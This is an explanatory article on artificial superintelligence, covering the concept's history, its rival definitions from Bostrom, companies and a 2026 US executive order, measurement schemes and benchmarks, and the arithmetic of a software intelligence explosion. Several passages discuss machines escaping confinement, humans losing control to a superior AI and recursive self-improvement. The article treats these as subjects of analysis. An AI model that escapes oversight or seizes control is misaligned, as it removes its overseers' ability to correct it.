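# Artificial superintelligence and the debate over AI's social consequences

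## What does "artificial superintelligence" mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive fields, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. For most of its history, only a small number of mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed it, and they wanted to know what would happen to people once such a machine existed. Technology companies and governments have since adopted the term and given it their own meanings. Economists study a separate subject, how machines affect jobs and wages, but public debate about AI often conflates the two.

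### Where the idea comes from

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the remark in a timeline of similar early arguments.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The breadth of this definition mattered to his argument because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones, a feedback loop that Good called an "intelligence explosion". A machine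 that could only beat everyone at chess would not start this loop. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, took up Good's definition and considered more ways that superhuman intelligence could arise. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) suggests that computers might become superhumanly intelligent, but so might large networks together with their users, or people with a close enough connection to their computers, and that biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and called its arrival "the Singularity". The word is older, which sometimes causes confusion.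 The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge noted that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, however fast, rather than superhuman intellect.

The present sense of "superintelligence" comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives a shorter definition, which he calls tentative: a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Neither definition strictly requires a machine. The 2014 book considers five routes to superintelligence: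 artificial intelligence, computer emulation of whole brains, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. The word "artificial" in ASI therefore excludes people with improved brains.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Bostrom requires performance that "greatly exceeds" that of humans, so a machine only a few per cent better than the best human specialists would not qualify. He does not give a number for how much better it must be, and it is hard to see what unit the number would be in. Speed has a unit, since a machine can do the same work ten times faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says there is no obvious way to multiply quality of thought by a factor. Bostrom instead uses a comparison with the gap between people and chimpanzees, which leaves the boundary vague.

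The 2014 definition compares the machine with the performance "of humans", which is less exact than the earlier wordings. Good had compared it with any individual, however clever, and Bostrom's 1998 version with the best human brains. Dropping "best" probably did not lower the standard, since elsewhere in the 2014 book Bostrom describes an "engineering superintelligence" as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best current human minds in engineering. But all these comparisons are with individuals. People working together in firms, laboratories and states do things that no individual can, so a machine might beat every specialist at her own subject and still fall short of what humanity achieves jointly. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would dominate the world must show either that it would outperform humanity as a whole or that outperforming every individual would be enough.

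"Cognitive performance" means results on intellectual tasks, so strength and dexterity do not count. How the system produces those results does not matter either. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, allowed for a classical AI program, a neural network, a combination of the two, or a human brain with extra circuitry.

Bostrom's definition also requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". His own counterexample is the chess program Deep Fritz, which beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006 but could not draft a contract or diagnose an illness. Getting better at chess or learning a few more games would not qualify it, because the requirement covers the whole range of problems that matter to people. The word "virtually" allows a few gaps, so a machine that outdid everyone at science, business and politics but wrote mediocre poetry would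 still count. A harder case is a system far above the human level in mathematics and programming but below it at running a long project with other people. Bostrom's wording excludes such a system, although he grants that superhuman ability in a single domain could be important.

### Three forms of superintelligence

A mind might be far above the human level in more than one way, and Bostrom distinguishes three.

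A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain closely enough to think as it does. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage of his in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, five hours contain nearly six years of round-the-clock thinking. At a million times human speed, one working day would hold about a thousand years of intellectual work. Because the rest of the world would not speed up, communication would seem slow to such a mind. Bostrom calculates that a signal to the other side of the globe would seem to take about as long as a jet flight does to a human passenger.

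Vinge questioned how far speed alone could go. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not produce a single human insight in a thousand years of thought. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on this weak version, when the strong version would shape the future.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and new ideas would appear very quickly. This is a change from Bostrom's position in 1998, when he denied that companies or the scientific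 community could count as superintelligences because they are not intellects and do badly at many things an individual does easily. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, which would also be true of MegaEarth.

It is also uncertain whether a larger population would perform as well as the example assumes. One participant in the reading-group discussion objected that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger scientific workforce does not produce geniuses in proportion. He blamed organisation, arguing that a scientific community can absorb only a limited amount of what its members find. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. These forum comments are weak evidence, since the figures behind them are not public. Still, Bostrom's criterion is performance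 rather than population size, so MegaEarth would not meet it if the objection is right.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom concedes that the concept is unclear, because nobody has encountered a mind above the human range. He illustrates it with minds that lack abilities most people have. Chimpanzees cannot do algebra, and neither more time nor more chimpanzees would change that. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, but they have no complex language. The difference lies in how the human brain is wired. Similarly, people with congenital amusia think normally in most respects but cannot recognise a simple tune, because they lack one specialised piece of circuitry. On a smaller scale, one exceptional writer produced *In Search of Lost Time*, and a large group of mediocre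 writers might never produce its equal. Bostrom suggests that there may be other talents that all humans lack, and that a mind with those talents would solve problems that people cannot solve at any speed or in any number.

The forms overlap in practice. People in a collective who communicate more and more closely may become parts of a single mind. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology for the other two.

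### Narrow AI, AGI, transformative AI and ASI

Narrow AI, such as Deep Fritz, performs well at one task or a limited set of tasks. It can be superhuman at those tasks, because "narrow" refers only to its range. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. In 2014, Bostrom described much the same target as machines with common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. ASI is as broad as AGI but far more capable.

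The fourth common term, transformative AI, covers any AI that has a large enough effect on the economy or society, whatever its level of intelligence.

| Term | A system qualifies if it... | The term describes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | performs well in one task or a limited set of tasks | ability |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks | ability |
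| Transformative AI | changes the economy or society on a very large scale | effects |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive fields | ability |

Software that could handle bookkeeping, routine legal drafting and customer enquiries about as well as an average employee, at a hundredth of the cost, could transform the labour market within a few years, because employers care about price and reliability as well as brilliance. Yet nobody would call it superintelligent, and if it could do nothing else, it would not even be AGI.

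In 1962, Good described a lesser kind of machine, in case his hopes for intelligent ones failed. It would have only "a modicum of intelligence" but an immense memory. Such machines would search for information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would be uninspired compared with the work of gifted people. Good still thought they would "almost certainly" transform scientific research and trade. Vinge also expected large effects on work before machines reached superhuman intelligence. The signs of progress he thought people would notice included the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and, eventually, true technological unemployment.

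A machine could meet the definition of ASI without transforming anything, for example if its owners kept it in a sealed laboratory and ignored its advice. Few writers expect that. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call machine superintelligence "a transformative development", and most people who take the idea seriously would agree. But this prediction does not follow from the definition alone. It also needs arguments about what people would let the machine do and how quickly the rest of the economy could respond.

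### What the definition leaves open

Bostrom's definition does not require consciousness, so a machine without subjective experience could still be superintelligent. In both 1998 and 2014, he deliberately left open whether a superintelligence would have such experience. He explained in the 2014 book that the answer might matter greatly for some moral questions, but that his subject was causes and consequences.

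The word "superintelligence" also leaves open what goals such a system would have, and does not imply that they would be good. To the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, Good replied in 1962 that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. Good's famous remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make included the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's two definitions differ on whether a superintelligence must be wise. The older one lists general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. His 2014 book takes wisdom to be the ability to get the important things approximately right, and describes an organisation that solves intellectual problems of almost every kind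 but neglects its precautions against catastrophe and collapses. That organisation could be a collective superintelligence under the later definition, but would have trouble meeting the earlier one.

Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without instructions, is another separate property. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed keeping superhuman devices under strict rules or in physical confinement so that people could examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge thought confinement was hopeless, but neither man doubted that a confined device would still be superhuman.

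A superintelligence also needs no body, although it might control some. Good imagined cheap robots whose "brains" sat in large central machines and sent orders to distant limbs. He expected intelligent machines to exchange information much faster than a human committee can, and thought that with tight enough communication it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Similarly, if a company runs a thousand copies of one program and the copies share what they learn, anyone asking whether the program is superintelligent must first decide whether to judge one copy or all thousand together.

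### Replacing people and surpassing them

Good's 1962 essay links unemployment to superhuman machines. The machines would design efficient robots, the robots would put people out of work, and the machines would then have to suggest political and economic remedies for the resulting trouble. The next essay in the volume, by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, is only about unemployment. Selfridge argued, perhaps not quite seriously, that being unemployed is harder than most jobs and that governments should pay people so well for it that they would give up half their income to have work.

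Forty years later, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) separated the two subjects, describing the ethical issues of superintelligence as "quite distinct" from those of current automation. Automation replaces people in a particular task when a machine can do it well enough and cheaply enough for an employer to prefer the machine. This has happened many times without machines being generally intelligent, and people still decided what to produce, how to share the proceeds and whether to permit the machines at all. Superintelligence raises the possibility that machines surpass humanity as the most capable agents, the ones whose plans prevail when plans conflict. Bostrom compares this to the situation of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. They are in this position because another species became better than they are at achieving its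 goals, a problem that employment policy would not have addressed.

The ideas of AI replacing human workers and AI surpassing humanity can overlap. A machine able to do every job would have most of the skills assumed in arguments about humans losing control of AI, and people may find it harder to direct a society once they no longer do the work of running it. Economists can study replacement in existing wage and employment records, but claims about surpassing humanity concern a machine that nobody has yet shown to exist, and they rest on theory, analogy and the behaviour of weaker systems.

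## Do companies, governments and researchers mean the same thing by it, and could a test settle it?

Bostrom's definition has no official standing, and the companies that now advertise superintelligence mostly do not use it. Their documents describe products and intentions, and several never define the word.

### What the companies want to build

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), that his company aims to give everyone an assistant that knows its user well, understands her goals and helps her reach them. It might work through glasses that see what she sees and hear what she hears. He contrasts this with rivals who would direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. The letter doesn't say how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence. "Personal" describes who directs the system, and an assistant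 could fit most of Zuckerberg's description without being better than people at anything.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, prefers the term "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) he describes very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, and he favours systems that address particular problems, within limits and without much autonomy. One of his examples is a "medical superintelligence" for diagnosis. A machine that outdid every doctor at diagnosis but could do nothing else would be narrow AI in Bostrom's terms. Suleyman also makes good behaviour part of the concept, while Bostrom leaves a superintelligence's goals open.

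OpenAI's usage is closer to Bostrom's. *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, uses the word for future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the company's idea of superintelligence is a system far above an economic benchmark. In *Reflections* (2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", but he did not define that sense.

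Sutskever left OpenAI and in 2024 co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose founding statement names a safe superintelligence as its one goal and one product. The statement doesn't define superintelligence either. Sutskever came closer to defining it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he described a mind that can learn to do every job and compared it to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who does not yet know very much. On its first day, such a machine would do worse than experts in nearly every field, so it would fail Bostrom's test, which concerns performance, though it might pass a year later.

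### "Superintelligence is arriving"

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving". His use of the word is much closer than Zuckerberg's to Bostrom's. In the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang writes of models that would "greatly surpass humanity in every field", and doubts that people could keep control of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are. He claims less for current models, which he thinks have nearly solved coding, gained powerful cyber abilities and become useful general-purpose aides. He argues that the remaining gaps are in know-how for particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer in intelligence.

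Much of Wang's case rests on a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had just announced the proof, which he said he found with the company's model, Claude. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. Wang reasons that if a model can help solve the hardest problem people have ever set themselves, lack of intelligence cannot be what limits it in ordinary jobs or in AI research.

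The proof may be wrong. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treats it as settled, but Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, describes it as still under mathematical scrutiny, and Common Dreams calls it unverified. Famous conjectures attract many wrong proofs, including some by good mathematicians, so it is safer to rely on the cautious reports until specialists finish checking. Even if the proof is correct, a professional mathematician and a model produced it together, and establishing what the model could have done without him would take some care.

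Wang's argument would have another problem even if the proof were correct, because he separates intelligence from performance and Bostrom's definition does not. A model that lacks the know-how to run an experiment does worse at experimental science than someone who has it, and the reason doesn't affect the comparison. The gaps Wang lists therefore count in full under Bostrom's definition. He may be right that they will close soon, but then his claim that superintelligence is "arriving" is a forecast.

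The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in a Common Dreams article, rejects the forecast. She wrote that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the software. The article also clarifies that Wang was not using "superintelligence" the way President Trump does.

### The American executive order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", the text of which Hindustan Times printed. It requires executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The stated reason is that today's frontier systems far exceed what anyone imagined when the older name came into use. A week before the signing, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the campaign as an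 attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art".

The order's third section gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), so the new name is not limited to those frontier systems. That provision, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covers any machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that can affect a real or virtual environment. It adds that such systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to formulate options for information or action.

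This definition does not compare the system with a human being. A spam filter meets every part of it. Its owner gives it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox, and it takes in messages, builds a statistical model from the ones users have marked as junk, and decides where each new message goes. A federal agency should therefore now use the term "Super Intelligence" when it writes about its spam filter. Film recommendations and card-fraud alerts also qualify, so the order covers a great deal of software that has been ordinary for twenty years. It does not cover all software. A payroll program that multiplies hours by a wage probably does not qualify, because it builds no model.

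Lawyers had criticised the statutory wording before anyone attached the new name to it. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), Nathan Walker approves of the wording's neutrality between techniques and its avoidance of speculation about human-like thought, but objects that it fails to distinguish general-purpose AI from narrow AI. He adds that the phrase "human-defined objectives" suits AI agents badly, since developers increasingly design them to set their own objectives. Under the executive order, the spam filter therefore certainly counts as Super Intelligence, but it is debatable whether a machine far above the human level would count if it had chosen its own goals.

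Congress made the statute's category broad so that many agencies could coordinate their work on AI, not to rank machines. Trump's order uses the same category because an executive order cannot change a statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), concludes that very little changes for most companies in the immediate future, because the order puts no obligations on private parties and contains no penalty.

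The order may matter more for the legislation it could lead to. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems, and to assess whether that definition should replace the existing one for AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026. There seems to be no public report that he delivered the proposal, but this is weak evidence that he did not, since, as Arnold & Porter note, the order does not specify whether anyone outside the White House will see it. Only Congress could enact the new definition. If it did, every law that relies on the present one might cover more or fewer technologies. A definition that required a minimum level of ability would exclude spam filters, and might also exempt them from rules that lawmakers wrote with such systems in mind.

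On the day of the deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump complained on social media that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial". He said of the new term that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". In October Trump had written that the White House considers anyone who prefers the old term "THE ENEMY". Atkins does use the new term, but that is far from requiring it. Bulusu (2026), in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*, reported that he spoke of the rise of "super intelligence (SI)" on 10 November.

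The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), says the SEC has statutory authority to define terms and that its staff could issue guidance or question companies whose filings use other words. It adds that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with an analysis of costs and benefits, and that companies might sue on the ground that the government was compelling their speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. Because the SEC supervises securities markets and what listed companies tell investors, such a rule would mainly affect annual reports and prospectuses and would not restrict what television presenters say.

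If the SEC did go ahead, investors might suffer. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton warns about "AI washing", the practice of labelling conventional software as AI to attract money or prestige. Dalton had in mind an even looser definition, from a 2018 defence act. If the SEC required a bank to describe its fraud alerts as super intelligence, the bank would be doing much the same thing.

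### One number for intelligence

Researchers have tried to replace arguments over wording with measurement. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter made the most general attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed dozens of definitions from psychology and computer science into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed that statement mathematically.

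Their set-up has two parties, an agent and an environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A chess program, a thermostat and a person could all be agents, and a game, a maze or a stock market could be an environment. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total in any one environment never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The formula defines an agent's intelligence as the sum of its expected total rewards across all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

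Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a game that takes 10 bits to specify counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter wanted this because it is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. It also means that any one environment as complicated as a law firm or a hospital has almost no effect on the score.

No one can compute $\Upsilon$, and faster computers would not help. Finding the shortest program that reproduces an environment requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and ruling them out requires knowing whether they will eventually produce the right output or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this. The sum that defines $\Upsilon$ also has infinitely many terms.

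Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They wrote environments as random short programs in a very simple programming language, ran several learning algorithms in a large sample of them and averaged the rewards. The more sophisticated algorithms generally scored higher, as hoped. But the result depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that with a bad enough choice of language, the supposedly optimal agent can score close to the minimum and a simple agent close to the maximum.

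The formula also has no threshold for superintelligence; it only ranks agents. Setting a threshold would require knowing how humans score, and nobody has tested people on a random sample of all computable environments.

### Levels of performance and generality

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system separately on how well it performs and how broad it is. A narrow system handles a specific task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To rate performance, they compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who can write English.

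| Level | Performance against skilled adults | Narrow example from 2023 | General example from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the Go program AlphaGo | none |
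| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | the chess program Stockfish | none; this would be ASI |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most of the tasks. This makes ASI easier to reach than under Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains. A machine slightly better than the best person at most tasks would be at Level 5, but it would not meet Bostrom's requirement that it "greatly" exceed human performance. Level 5 is also the highest level, so a machine a thousand times more capable would have the same rating.

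Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate matter with its own scale, from a tool that people operate to an agent that acts by itself. They outline the properties that a good set of test tasks should have and say that the set would have to change as people think of new tasks, but they do not supply the test itself. Until somebody assembles it, two examiners can apply the same scheme to the same model and get different levels by choosing different tasks.

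### Better than whom?

Level 5 compares a machine with every skilled adult, one at a time. OpenAI's founders mentioned the output of a large corporation, and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses the most demanding comparison, with humanity as a whole. Machines could reach these thresholds many years apart or close together, depending on how easily they can be copied and made to cooperate.

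The conditions of a comparison can matter as much as the choice of opponent. In 2025 Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In its best configuration the system diagnosed about 85 per cent of them correctly, while a group of 21 experienced doctors averaged about 20 per cent. The doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and search engines they could normally consult. The experiment is a fair test of the system against a single unaided doctor, but it does not show that the system would outperform a hospital, which is the comparison a patient choosing between them would need.

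The Riemann Hypothesis is an unusual case because it lets us compare the model with a whole profession. Generations of mathematicians, with access to one another's work, tried to prove it and failed. If the proof holds and the model did the essential part, it did better than the field's combined efforts and would meet even Tegmark's standard, though only on this one problem.

Mathematics has another advantage, since people can check a proof that they could not have found. Chess has it too, because the loser can see that she has lost, but most fields do not. If a machine recommended an economic policy that every economist thought mistaken, examiners could not simply mark it wrong, because a superintelligence might disagree with the economists and be right. The examiners would have to wait for the results, perhaps for years, and then argue about what caused them. An exam written by people works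 well up to its writers' level, so it is much easier to show that a system is not superintelligent than to show that it is.

### A late-2026 model under three definitions

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a good model for testing the definitions because its results are uneven.

It is extremely strong in mathematics. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of 43 research-level problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. It then solved the last problem in the set that no AI system had solved. Probably no single mathematician could do as well across so many specialities, though a proper comparison would need people to sit the same test.

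Results on unfamiliar puzzles are less clear. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the lower figure for comparison with other models. Bostrom's definition does not depend on how a system gets its results, so someone applying it could accept the higher figure, provided that the extra software counts as part of the machine. Even so, 99.9 per cent on a test that people can complete is evidence that the model has caught up with them, and the test cannot measure anything beyond that.

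OSWorld (Xie and colleagues, 2024), the usual test of computer use, has a similar limit. It consists of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and the students who tried them completed about 72 per cent. Leading models had reached roughly that level by early 2026. A model with a perfect score would outperform those students, but many of them did not know the programs well, and an experienced office worker might find the tasks easy.

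The model looks weakest on longer research tasks. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A small independent study suggests a similar weakness, although it mainly used a different company's model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

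| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra superintelligent? | Deciding consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | No | no large lead over people in puzzles, computer use or long research |
| *Levels of AGI* | No; near the top in mathematics, much lower as a general system | the level it reaches on most tasks |
| Executive order of September 2026 | Yes | it makes predictions and decisions for objectives that people set |

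The general rating under the DeepMind scheme is the hardest to give. An examiner who drew most of her tasks from written exams could defend Level 3, while one who preferred day-long projects might stop at Level 1 or 2. ARC-AGI-3 does not help much, because the scheme's ratings depend on the percentage of skilled adults the model beats, and that percentage can't be worked out from the statement that people can solve every game. None of the results above would justify Level 5 for the model as a whole.

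All three verdicts are compatible with the same facts. Bostrom requires a large lead over people in almost every field, so a system that excels in only one does not qualify. Morris and colleagues give partial credit, which makes their scheme better for tracking progress. The order does not compare AI with people, and the verdict under it would be the same for a model from 2016. When a company, a president and a philosopher disagree over whether superintelligence exists, they may therefore not disagree about what any machine can do. Definitions also matter to legislators, because bills that would ban superintelligence need one that a court can apply.

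### Is intelligence one quantity?

Some critics think the attempt to define superintelligence is confused. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. On his view, there are many kinds of thinking, and animals and machines have them in different mixtures, so there is no single scale that places superintelligence above people. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, but this does not make it more or less intelligent than people overall.

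Psychologists have evidence for something like a single scale of ability in people. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later work has confirmed the pattern many times. But the pattern describes human beings, who all have much the same kind of brain, and it may not hold for machines. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about half of one per cent on games that people could solve, although such models were already doing advanced mathematics. Anyone who had judged the models' general ability by their mathematics would have been badly wrong. Wang's argument from the Riemann Hypothesis could fail in the same way, because it depends on the assumption that whoever can solve the hardest problem can handle the easier ones. However, the gap in ARC-AGI-3 scores mostly closed within six months,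 so uneven abilities may even out quickly.

The usual reply to Kelly is that superintelligence does not need a single scale. If a machine is better than people in each field we list, say mathematics, medicine, law and persuasion, then it is better overall however much weight anyone gives to each field. Kelly's objection is sound only when each side is better in some fields, as with a squirrel and a person, because the overall ranking then depends on the weights. Similarly, the choice of programming language in Legg and Hutter's formula would not affect which of two agents ranked higher if one earned more reward than the other in every environment.

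No agent can literally lead in *every* environment, though. Whenever two agents would act differently in the same situation, someone can write a game that rewards only what the second agent does, and the first agent will lose it. Nobody would mind losing such a silly game, but the example shows that the reply works only for a limited list of fields, which somebody has to choose. Bostrom makes this choice with the phrase "domains of interest", without much discussion.

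The word "virtually" brings back some of the difficulty. If a machine leads in 95 fields out of 100, one again has to judge how much weight the other five deserve. The answer also depends on how finely one divides the fields. Medicine might count as one field in which the machine leads, or as fifty, including several in which it does not. "Greatly exceeds" is even harder to apply. One can rank legal work by quality without having a unit to measure the gaps, and a unit that suited law would probably not suit medicine.

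I think the reply succeeds against the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, and these problems leave the concept with a wide and blurred edge.

Kelly's second argument is about engineering. He says that every design involves trade-offs, so no machine will be the best at everything. This could be true of a single compact mind, but it is less persuasive about a large computer system, which can hold many specialised programs and pass each problem to the right one. Such a system is still limited by its cost and by the difficulty of getting its parts to work together on problems that belong to no single speciality. GPT-6 Astra is excellent at mathematics but still needs human help with long research tasks, which suggests that the second difficulty remained in late 2026.

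## How could AI pass far beyond human ability, and how soon might society feel it?

GPT-6 Astra's trouble with long research tasks matters beyond its rating because developing better AI is itself a long research task. If machines could do this research without help, each generation could build a better one, which might lead to the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. In economists' current models, whether this happens depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

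### The arithmetic of the feedback loop

AI developers can improve a system with more computing power or with better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more out of the same chips. New chip factories take years to build, so the fastest version of the feedback argument involves only software.

Suppose a company has AI systems that can do everything its human researchers do. These systems find a way to run AI with half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. The larger workforce does more work each month, but the next improvement also takes more work because the easy ones have already been found. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the amount of work each improvement takes, and otherwise slows.

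In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduced this race to one number, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

At *r* = 2, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, to double efficiency, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling also doubles the effort available per month, so the next one takes 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71 times as long. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work as the last, and so 2.38 ÷ 2 = 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before it.

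| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about 3.4 years. Software must have some maximum efficiency, so the formula would stop being accurate before then.

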